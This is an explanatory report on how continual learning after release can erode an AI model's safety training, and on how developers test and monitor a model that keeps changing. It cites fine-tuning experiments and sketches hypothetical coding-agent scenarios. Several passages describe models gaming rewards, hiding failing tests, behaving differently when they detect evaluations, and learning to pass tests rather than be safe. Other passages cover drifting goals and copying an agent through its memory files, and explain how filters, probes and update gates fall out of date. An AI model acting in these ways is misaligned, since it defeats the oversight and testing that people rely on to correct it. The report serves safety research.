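The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked dangerous. Next, they used an adapter to fine-tune the model on school mathematics problems, film-review classification or Python code. They then sent it harmful requests from three test sets and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply.

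The rate was 66.0% after training on mathematics, 46.4% after code and 6.2% after film reviews. None of this training data was harmful. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with harmful requests and answers, the rates rose to 76.7%, 86.9% and 78.3% respectively.

Training on clean mathematics problems did most of the damage that training on poisoned ones did, while training on clean film reviews did little. The film-review task requires only a label, which may disturb the model's longer replies less, but the experiments did not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot judge how dangerous an update is by whether its data looks harmless.

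These experiments measured a loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, but the figures are not estimates for commercial assistants, which probably receive much more safety training. The experiments also used one fine-tuning job at a time, so they don't show whether hundreds of small updates would do more or less damage. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect gradual, cumulative learning to offer more opportunities for failure. Their hypothetical example is a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

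### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

New training can also give a model tendencies that nobody intended to teach. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, lists writing insecure code and cheating as examples of the narrow bad behaviour.

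If programmers accept quick, unsafe fixes, CodeBot might therefore learn to behave badly outside coding as well as to write insecure code. However, the existing findings come from deliberate training on bad behaviour, whereas a live stream would mix unsafe fixes with a great deal of ordinary work. It is still unclear what share of unsafe fixes would be enough to change the wider behaviour of a model that learns from use.

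Good behaviour may spread in the same way. In the OpenAI post, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. They report improvements across dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including some outside the training areas, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is a company's account of its own work, but it suggests that broad generalisation could help developers as well as hinder them.

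#### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how a harmless trained habit spread. The company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found a cause.

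ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problems without those words.

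The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet creature words increased by almost the same proportion with and without them. A plausible mechanism is that some of the weights that produce a goblin joke in one personality also produce replies in the others.

Training on the model's own writing could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning makes the word more frequent, developers include some of the model's answers in later training examples, and the next round makes the model even more likely to use it. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

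OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding product to suppress those words. The investigation did not compare the results with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test of the cause. Still, OpenAI's explanation is convincing, given the difference between personalities, the reward scores and the parallel rise.

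This happened across developer-controlled releases, not through live learning like that of Cursor's Composer. But the loop needs only a reward and the reuse of outputs, and CodeBot has both when it learns from files it helped write. Goblins were also easy to count, while a slight increase in flattery would be harder to detect because it can't be found by searching for a single word.

### Replaying old examples

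The most direct way to protect an old behaviour is to keep practising it. Alssum and colleagues obtained some of their best results with Dark Experience Replay, or DER. Before the new training starts, DER saves harmful requests together with the raw scores that the safety-trained model assigns to possible next words. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty if the updated model's scores differ from the saved ones:

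L = L_new + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖².

L_new is the loss on the new task, f(x) gives the updated model's scores for a saved request x, z contains the saved scores, and λ is the weight given to the old behaviour. The penalty is zero when the updated model's scores for the saved requests exactly match the saved scores.

The next table shows the results with clean training data. The last column gives the share of programming problems the model solved after training on code.

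| Method | Unsafe replies after mathematics | After film reviews | After code | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER: replay saved requests and scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM: adjust conflicting gradients | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF: preserve internal representations | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
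| MagMax: merge models after training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC: penalise changes to important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER used 250 saved examples alongside 5,000 new ones for mathematics and film reviews, and 500 alongside 10,000 for code. In the mathematics experiment with a tenth of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 saved examples and 3.5% with only 50. DER also reduced the rate on the mathematics task for two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B.

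A-GEM uses the saved examples differently. It computes the safety gradient that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. When the new gradient conflicts with it, A-GEM subtracts the conflicting part:

g_new − [(g_new · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

In the earlier two-weight example, g_old is the safety gradient, (−1, 2). A-GEM changes the new-task gradient from (3, −1) to (2, 1). The dot product of (2, 1) and (−1, 2) is zero, so a sufficiently small step improves performance on the new task while leaving the loss on the saved safety examples nearly unchanged.

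When a tenth of the new data was poisoned, A-GEM's attack success rates rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, depending on the task. This fits the distinction between forgetting and conflict. A model can learn mathematics and still refuse harmful requests if training avoids a few directions, but an example of obeying a harmful request directly contradicts an example of refusing it. DER did better, allowing unsafe replies to only 4.8% of requests even when harmful examples made up 30% of the mathematics training set.

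Replay leads models to refuse more legitimate requests. In the mathematics experiment with poisoned data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary model's rate was lower partly because it had stopped refusing most requests of any kind. Still, a security engineer who asks CodeBot to explain vulnerabilities would notice a 14% refusal rate.

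The method also protects only what its saved examples represent. A developer can write examples of refusing malware requests without storing any private conversations, but preserving the many small skills that customers value would require a much broader collection, and some of the best examples might belong to users. The model could lose a habit that nobody thought to include and still answer every saved request correctly.

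### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no stored conversations during the new training. It estimates how important each weight is to earlier behaviour and makes changes to important weights expensive. Its loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θᵢ* is its value after safety training. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to changes in that weight. Suppose λ is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.5 each. This adds 1.25 to the loss for a weight with F = 10, but only 0.0125 for one with F = 0.1. The penalty therefore strongly favours changing the less important weight.

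EWC did poorly in practice. It left the attack success rate at 44.8% after mathematics training, and after code training the model solved fewer than half as many programming problems as the ordinary one (see table). Alssum and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to balance retention against learning. Another likely reason is that the penalty treats each weight separately, although a model's behaviour depends on how the weights act together. Many changes that each look unimportant could together make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

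When a system is updated frequently, the developer must also decide whether to reset θ* after each update, a choice that a single fine-tuning job does not involve. Suppose a weight with F = 1 moves by 0.1 in the same direction at each of 30 updates. If the developer resets θ* to the latest checkpoint every time, the penalty for each move is only 0.005. If θ* stays at the original checkpoint, the penalty for the total movement of 3 is 4.5. Keeping the original checkpoint limits long-term drift better, but the penalty then also applies to useful changes learned months ago whenever the system is updated.

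Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights change more freely, because it penalises changes in the model's internal representation of the new training examples rather than changes in the weights. The model trained with it rarely gave harmful replies and refused only about 3% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the mathematics experiment. But when 20% of the training data was poisoned, the attack success rate rose to 55.6%. The results below 20% need some caution, because the paper reports identical attack rates for LwF with clean data and with 10% poison on all three tasks.

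Chen and colleagues suggest, as a research direction, putting safety constraints in frozen layers and letting only separate adapters learn users' preferences. This would keep the weights that encode the constraints unchanged, though an adapter could still alter the signals passing through those layers. The behaviour of the whole system would need testing before anyone could rely on this design.

### Changing only a few memory slots

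Sparse memory finetuning is meant to keep new training from overwriting what the model already knows. The model contains memory layers with many small slots, and any piece of text activates only a few of them. Training updates only the slots most specific to the new material.

The choice of memory slots matters because some are active for almost everything the model reads. A slot that is active for both a new software library and ordinary English grammar is a poor place to store facts about the library. TF-IDF, a scoring rule from text search, gives high scores to words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. Applied to memory slots, it gives high scores to those that are often active for the new material but seldom active for other text.

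*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compares sparse memory finetuning with full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters for teaching a model individual facts. After the update, the researchers tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, the same kind of school mathematics problems that Alssum and colleagues used. Sparse memory finetuning taught the model more of the target facts and caused much less forgetting on both tests than LoRA and full fine-tuning, which both caused catastrophic forgetting.

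Part of the advantage came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. When every method used AdamW, a common optimiser, sparse memory finetuning learned about as much as the others and still forgot less. Switching to SGD, a simpler optimiser, reduced its forgetting further but did not similarly benefit the other methods. The researchers tried several adapter settings for LoRA and reported the best, which makes the comparison fairer to LoRA.

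*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have finished their main training. In tests of factual learning, the sparse method adapted quickly with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. The paper also introduces a way to score memory slots using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This scoring improved retention when the new material gave a weak learning signal, though the best balance between learning and retention depended on the task.

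These results make sparse updates a promising way to add facts to a released model, but they provide less evidence about how such updates affect refusals. While a new fact can occupy a few slots, a lesson such as "be less cautious when a customer seems annoyed" would affect many kinds of conversation. The model might also become easier to persuade without losing its mathematics score, so low forgetting on GSM8K does not replace a safety test.

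### Learning from the model's own attempts

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on answers that its current version produces. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it on answers from a dataset, which may be very different from anything it would have written. On-policy training could reduce forgetting by staying close to the model's existing behaviour, since each update mostly makes some of the model's own answers more likely than others. Harrington and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment gives this only modest support, because GRPO's advantage in retaining old facts largely disappeared once they removed the noisy data.

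The method cannot teach CodeBot about a new library if CodeBot never produces a correct answer about it, because the reward has nothing good to strengthen. Learning from its own attempts also does not protect a model from bad habits that the reward encourages. The goblin habit grew through reinforcement learning on answers the model had generated itself, and Cursor's Composer learned from its own behaviour to make broken tool calls.

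### Certifying a region of safe updates

The remedies above are meant to make damage less likely. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead compute a region around the current weights in which a chosen property provably holds. Training can use any data and any method, as long as the final weights stay inside that region.

Formally, let φ measure error on an earlier task and δ be the highest error the developer will accept. A region T is safe if the average error satisfies

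E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T,

where x is an input and y its correct answer. In the main method, T is a box that gives each weight a permitted minimum and maximum. If an update puts a weight outside its range, the system moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

A classifier with two weights shows how the proof works. It computes 2w₁ + w₂ for a certain input and answers correctly when the sum is positive. The current weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, which give 1.5. If the box lets w₁ vary between 0.7 and 1.3, and w₂ between −0.9 and −0.1, the lowest possible sum is 2(0.7) − 0.9 = 0.5, which is still positive. Every combination in the box therefore gives the right answer for that input, without any need to test each one. For a larger network, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer.

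The certificate rests on a sample of test cases, so it needs a margin for chance. For an error rate between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires the worst-case error on N test examples to be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the accepted chance of a mistaken certificate. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee at least 90% accuracy, the developer would have to show at least 93.9% throughout the box on the sample.

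The experiments used small models or changed only a small part of the model. For handwritten digits, the researchers used a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For photographs, they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the first task and then updated only its last layer. For language, they kept the large models' embeddings fixed and trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. The trained models often kept useful accuracy on the original task and learned the new one about as well as models trained with other methods.

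That does not come close to certifying an assistant that writes free text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that their bounds become looser as networks grow deeper and wider. Uncertainty in the early layers passes through every later layer. The safe ranges for the early layers' weights may therefore shrink until those layers are effectively frozen, in which case the method could guarantee good behaviour mainly by preventing the model from learning.

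A safe region can be large in directions that don't help with the next task. In one digit experiment, a standard box-shaped region allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to as much as 73% when the researchers used a small sample of future data to decide which weights needed room to change. A developer who cannot predict what users will teach the model next would not have such a sample. After several tasks, the model must stay inside the overlap of all their safe regions, which can shrink with each task.

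Even a perfect certificate would cover only the property and inputs that the developer specified. A guarantee of 95% average accuracy in detecting hate speech allows failures on one input in 20, and those failures could be concentrated in one kind of attack. A similar property for "does not help with malware" would be hard to define, because the developer would need a reliable way to score any program the model might write.

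### Whether an agent's goals could change

The experiments so far count things such as unsafe replies and forgotten facts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues, more speculatively, that learning after release could change an agent's goals. It relies mainly on reasoning and analogies to people.

Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of the values they want. Once an agent is learning from its work, its training tasks come from that work instead. The essay compares this to an extra phase of training whose objective is to do well at the job. Jobs that last weeks might also strengthen the agent's habit of planning for distant outcomes. An agent that keeps a service running could learn to treat alarms as obstacles if it gets credit for nights without them.

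Safety training also loses what the essay calls its last-mover advantage. At present, developers can correct a model at the end of training and then freeze it. With continual learning, the model keeps training on other things for months after the correction. The evidence on refusals supports this part of the argument, since it shows that later training can undo safety training. It doesn't show that the affected models acquired new goals, because a model may answer a harmful request only because it has lost the habit of refusing.

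Reflection could be another route. The essay uses Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People sometimes do this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. They may then care about animals they had ignored, or accept conclusions that most others find appalling.

An agent might begin such reflection because its goals conflict or because its instructions do not cover a situation. Developers may even encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the model's intended values, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine those values and come to endorse them. A change in an agent's picture of the world might also prompt reflection. If it valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness did not exist, it would have to work out what, if anything,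 to value instead.

Unlike a chatbot without memory, a learning agent could save any such conclusion and build on it later. But the argument also depends on agents questioning their highest-level goals, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers doubt they would. A good engineer, for example, can spend all day asking which method to use without asking whether to work for the company. The essay replies that questioning subgoals is useful for difficult work, and that the habit could extend to higher-level goals. Researchers could begin to study how often that happens in agents with long-term memory.

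Shared memory could then spread a changed goal to other copies, in the same way that traits spread between models, as described earlier. The three processes could reinforce one another. For example, a job might reward an agent for gaining influence over its colleagues, reflection might turn that habit into a general aim, and shared memory might pass the aim on. Each step seems possible, but the likelihood of all three happening is hard to estimate.

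#### Bounded updates and repeated training

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers all these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable. An unbounded learner can move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint testers examined. If an agent instead stores its lessons as text within fixed limits, people can look for worrying changes in its aims and delete the memories responsible.

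The essay credits a writer called Egg Syntax with identifying a weakness of readable text. An agent whose personality and lessons are stored in ordinary files could copy itself by copying those files, without stealing the model's weights. A limit on the amount of text is also a rough measure of safety, because one sentence telling CodeBot to ignore its reviewers could matter more than a thousand notes about indentation.

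According to the essay, companies will probably avoid publicly releasing agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if text-based learning is good enough for most office work. But if open models with unrestricted learning become clearly more capable, other developers will face competitive pressure to do the same. Companies might also keep such agents for their own research, where a change in the agents' goals could do harm before any public release.

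The other main safeguard is to repeat character training before each day's release, which the essay also recommends to counter bad habits learned from feedback. Continual learning could even speed up repairs, because the developer could train on a newly discovered failure at once instead of adding another line to the agent's instructions.

The replay experiments are encouraging, since a few hundred examples preserved refusals through fine-tuning that otherwise destroyed them. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results suggest that training on good character can also carry over to situations the developer did not include. But refusing a recognisable harmful request is a much narrower behaviour than keeping good values through months of work. If CodeBot's users reward it every day for hiding its mistakes, no experiment described here shows whether a short daily lesson in honesty would be enough to counteract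 that.

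## Testing and monitoring a model that changes

Any update can weaken a model's safeguards, so a developer has to keep checking them after release.

### How a test result goes out of date

Suppose that, before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Barez imagines, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post, how six months of learning could undo these behaviors without anyone attacking the system.

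CodeBot could learn how to exploit software from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons. The report that it gives "limited help" would then be out of date, although nobody meant to teach it this skill.

CodeBot could also become less likely to refuse requests it should refuse. Users who meet a refusal often reply that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from users' satisfaction, it learns to comply when people object. The feedback doesn't correct this, because criminals are also satisfied when they get working malware.

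Finally, CodeBot could learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to write formally and probe one topic systematically, so a model could become more cautious when it meets that style and less cautious elsewhere. Similarly, Cassano has seen models detect fake environments, and he says in the Sequoia Capital podcast that they try out tricks there to earn more reward. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the result would stay the same while behaviour in ordinary use got worse.

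Barez's scenarios are hypothetical, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how refusals change over several updates. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, they trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. After each task they sent the model 240 harmful requests and recorded the share it obeyed, called the harmful compliance rate.

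Llama complied with 5.8% of the requests at the start, 30.4% after training on code, still 30.4% after the summaries, and 43.3% after the science questions. Both models ended above their starting rates in all six possible task orders. On average, Llama's rate rose to 33.5%, and Mistral's rose from 52.1% to 68.7%.

The order made a large difference. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% when it trained on science questions first, but ended at an average of 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tried each update separately on the original model would therefore have judged the science questions fairly safe. The damage also does not grow steadily. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after the last task. A developer could not work out an evaluation's expiry date from these results, which are less regular than the "half-life" Barez speaks of.

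Each task had 5,000 training examples, and the models were small, whereas a live product would mix many kinds of work in each update. The figures therefore show that harmless updates can add up to serious damage, but not how fast this would happen to a commercial assistant.

### What an update gate can check in a few hours

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews a new version of a ChatGPT model. Automated tests measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talk to the model to judge how it feels to use. Safety tests focus on harm a malicious user could do and, for the most capable models, also cover help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company then gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version.

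Little of this beyond the automated tests fits into Composer's five-hour cycle. Expert testing depends on people's time, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues that present evaluation methods cost too much to repeat continually. A developer could run automated tests on every checkpoint and a full review once a month, but at Composer's pace about 146 checkpoints would reach users between full reviews.

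Even a full review can let a bad update through. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the review had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

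OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update on a Thursday, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. A company releasing a checkpoint every five hours would have shipped about 14 more in those three days, and would then have had to find out which one started the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about deception, reliability or personality block a release. These changes should catch the same fault next time, but not necessarily one that nobody has thought to test for.

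The company also saw cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. A gate that tests checkpoints only with an empty memory store would miss such cases. CodeBot's developer would need to test each checkpoint with stores of different sizes and contents, which multiplies the work.

A coding test also failed to reveal lost safeguards when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with four methods that differed in how they rehearsed old safety examples. All four versions scored between 53.2 and 54.1 points on coding, but one obeyed 1.0% of the harmful requests and another obeyed 69.6%. The versions refused between 3.9% and 66.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

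Correct answers also change. If CodeBot learns a new version of a library, a test written for the old version will mark its right answers wrong. In her keynote, Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent inputs alike and so needs no answer key. Her example is a self-driving car that should respect traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change. A tester might check that CodeBot refuses the same malware request in Python and in Rust. The method would not reveal that CodeBot had become equally willing to write malware in both languages. Chan also notes that nobody has yet applied it to continual learning.

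### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose CodeBot obeys 1% of harmful requests and its developer wants to know if an update has doubled that to 2%. The developer wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise and accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. For comparing two rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula gives the number of prompts for each checkpoint:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

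The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts. The 240 prompts used in the experiment with Llama and Mistral would detect this doubling only about 15% of the time. They are enough to detect large changes such as Llama's, but from a starting rate of 1% they would reliably detect only a rise to about 5.5% or more.

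A model can generate 2,300 replies within a few hours, but people cannot read that many for every checkpoint, so another model has to judge them. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as harmful, the measured rates rise to about 2% and 3%, and the same comparison takes about 3,900 prompts.

Frequent updates also produce frequent false alarms. With 146 checkpoints a month and a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven would set off an alarm even if the model never changed for the worse. Roughly half would be apparent improvements, so three or four harmless updates would be held back each month.

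The developer could require a second test, with fresh prompts for both checkpoints, to confirm any apparent rise. That would cut false alarms of this kind to about one a year, but both tests would have to detect a real doubling, so the chance of catching it would fall from 80% to 64%. A stricter threshold with more prompts avoids this loss.

| What the developer wants | Prompts for each checkpoint |
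|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| The same, when the judge mislabels 1% of safe replies | 3,900 |
| The same with a perfect judge, and at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month | 5,800 |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 1.02% | 3.9 million |

The last row matters when a model changes slowly. If each update raises harmful compliance by 0.02 percentage points, no practical comparison with the previous checkpoint will detect it. After a month of 146 updates, compliance will have risen by about 2.9 points, for example from 1% of harmful requests to nearly 4%, even though every update may have passed the gate.

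#### Comparing with the reference checkpoint

The remedy is to compare each new checkpoint with the reference checkpoint as well as the previous one. In this example, the rate reaches 2% after 50 updates, or about ten days, and from then on each test with 2,300 prompts has at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the end of the month, a test is almost certain to detect it.

The reference checkpoint is worth testing once on tens of thousands of prompts, because a chance error in its measured rate would distort every later comparison. Once that rate is known almost exactly, testing each later checkpoint on only about 1,000 prompts is enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

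Barez proposes drift bounds based on the same idea. A developer would have to keep the model within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation. The proposal depends on choosing the right measure of distance. CodeBot is supposed to move away from its reference checkpoint as it learns new libraries, so a limit on all change would restrict useful learning. A limit on harmful compliance alone would not catch an increase in sycophancy.

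Holding a model close to a reference version also keeps any flaws in the reference. Mistral already obeyed 52.1% of the harmful requests before any further training, and a perfect drift bound would have preserved that rate.

### Trying out many possible histories before release

A gate checks one update at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out, before release, how months of updates could change a system. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, which combines its capabilities with its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse, flatter or tell the truth). Like personality traits in psychology, the profile predicts behaviour more conveniently than a full record of the system's history, though never perfectly. It leaves out particular facts, such as a password that CodeBot has memorised.

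Their main proposal is a sandbox, a closed environment in which many copies of a system go through long series of sessions in parallel. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves to test specific conditions and attacks, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection, and the system learns from it just as it would after release.

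The sandbox switches learning off at regular intervals and tests each copy. One copy of CodeBot might spend its simulated months with careful reviewers and another with programmers in a hurry. If the second copy starts to hide failing tests after 40 sessions, evaluators have found a way the model can develop a bad habit before this happens with any customer.

The recorded histories also serve as training data for a predictive monitor. Each example consists of the system's state, what it encountered next, and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor learns from many such examples to forecast how a given copy will develop and to estimate how uncertain each forecast is. There is a small precedent for this kind of forecasting, limited to learning within a single context window. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Bigelow and others, who used a statistical model to predict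 how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context.

#### Obstacles to forecasting

The forecasts assume that similar systems with similar experiences develop in similar ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may be false. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference d between two starting points grows roughly as

d × e^(λt),

where t is time and λ measures how fast the difference grows. Suppose that differences between two copies of CodeBot double every ten updates, and that a forecast becomes useless once they are 100 times as large as at the start. This takes about 66 updates, or two weeks at one every five hours. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about one more week.

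A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, depending on where it starts. Stored notes could produce this effect, because a note influences what the agent does and so what it writes next. If every sandbox copy starts near the same good pattern, the evaluators learn nothing about the other patterns.

Sandbox tests can easily miss rare bad outcomes. If one history in 1,000 ends badly, 300 sandbox runs have a 74% chance of showing nothing wrong. Evaluators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad outcome. In a product with a million separate learners, the same rate would mean about 1,000 bad copies. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for the unusual inputs that lead to a bad pattern.

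Testers can show that a model is sensitive to small differences in its starting point by finding one pair of nearly identical copies that drift apart, but they can't rule out sensitivity however many runs they do without seeing this. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible for learning AI systems but have not measured how common they are.

The paper suggests that developers choose designs that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two systems closer together whenever they receive the same input. If each update shrinks the difference between them by 10%, only about 12% of it remains after 20 updates. This makes forecasting much easier, but it also makes the effect of any old lesson fade, so a strongly contractive CodeBot could not remember a rare but important correction for long. The paper also proposes limits on how much experience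 a system can accumulate before evaluators check it again, and circuit breakers that stop learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

#### Objections to the sandbox

Memory built up over months of real use is hard to simulate. At 20 interactions a working day, six months of use is about 2,600 interactions, so 3,000 such histories would take nearly eight million. A large laboratory may be able to afford that. Making the histories realistic is harder, because a person's notes and corrections reflect a job, colleagues and habits that nobody has modelled. Jackson and colleagues had the same difficulty when training Composer, and in a sandbox the errors of simulated users could accumulate from session to session. Starting some runs from copies of real memory stores, with their owners' consent, might reduce the problem.

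Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several other objections:

- Some might argue that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this is possible and say that only experiments with present systems can settle it.
- Users already build so many kinds of agent that nobody can test them all. In their view this is a further reason to study how agents develop.
- Filters on a system's outputs might be enough. They reply that filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late.
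- Evaluators already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what they could become. The aim is similar, but these tests ignore what a particular copy goes on to experience.
- Researchers on older learning systems simply test after every step. That works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general assistant that learns separately for each user.

The last reply is much weaker for a product with one shared model. Composer, for example, has a single history, and Cursor tests it after every step, though on far fewer behaviours than Pacchiardi and colleagues would want. For such a product, a developer gains more from improving the gate than from simulating thousands of histories. The case for the sandbox is strongest when each customer's copy learns separately.

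### Watching the model in use

Developers also check a model while people use it. Some filters scan users' messages and the model's replies, and other monitors scan its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before answering. Developers usually tune these tools to the checkpoint they tested before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a monitor can flag requests the model has since learned to handle well, and miss new kinds of failure as the model's reasoning changes.

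Suppose a filter gives every reply a suspicion score, and the developer sets the threshold so that it catches 90% of harmful replies and flags 1% of ordinary ones. An update then changes CodeBot's style, and its harmful replies score one standard deviation lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the same threshold now catches only about 61% of them. An update that wrongly passes the gate's tests may also make the filter out of date, so the gate and the filter can fail together.

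Another kind of monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to find a pattern in them, such as signs of a harmful request. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and take far less compute to run. But further training can change the pattern. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful examples turned the direction that represents harmfulness by an average of 54.4°. A probe fixed to the old direction would pick up roughly 58% of the signal along the new one, since the cosine of 54.4° is 0.58. This is an extreme case, because the training was deliberately harmful, but it is still a good reason to retrain probes as the model changes.

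#### A separate history for every user

In one of Chan's scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model, updated every minute. That makes 720,000 new checkpoints a day. Testing each one with 2,300 prompts would require about 1.7 billion replies a day, so a developer would have to test a sample of the models or test only after large changes.

Averages across users would hide the worst cases. If 100 of 100,000 separate copies of CodeBot learned to obey half of all harmful requests while the rest still obeyed 1%, the overall rate would be only about 1.05%. The developer has to look at how the copies differ, and especially at the worst ones.

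Privacy makes it harder to find out why one copy changed, because an investigator may need the conversations it learned from, and these can contain a company's unpublished code. If the developer has promised not to keep them, it can find the changed behaviour but not its cause. Running the tests inside the customer's own systems and collecting only the scores would protect the conversations, but the developer still couldn't find the cause. The detailed learning logs that Barez wants would help, but they raise the same privacy problem as provenance records.

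Users can report problems that no metric covers. OpenAI checked for verbal tics after complaints that a model was overfamiliar, and it included the word "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen it a few times. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend reporting channels like those that doctors use for the side effects of medicines. However, people report what annoys or alarms them, so reporting works better for verbal tics than for flattery or for malware that the user wanted.

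#### Tests that become lessons

A model that learns from every interaction can also learn from its tests. Barez expects that continuous evaluation could teach a model to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. Chan raises the same concern, especially when the evaluation is a by-product of ordinary feedback, which the model already learns from.

The developer can prevent the direct leak simply by copying the system, switching off learning in the copy, testing it there and then deleting it, much as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for their sandbox. This works only if the test questions never enter the live system's learning stream. They would leak again if an engineer pasted a failed test into a conversation with CodeBot to ask what went wrong, or published it on a page that CodeBot later reads.

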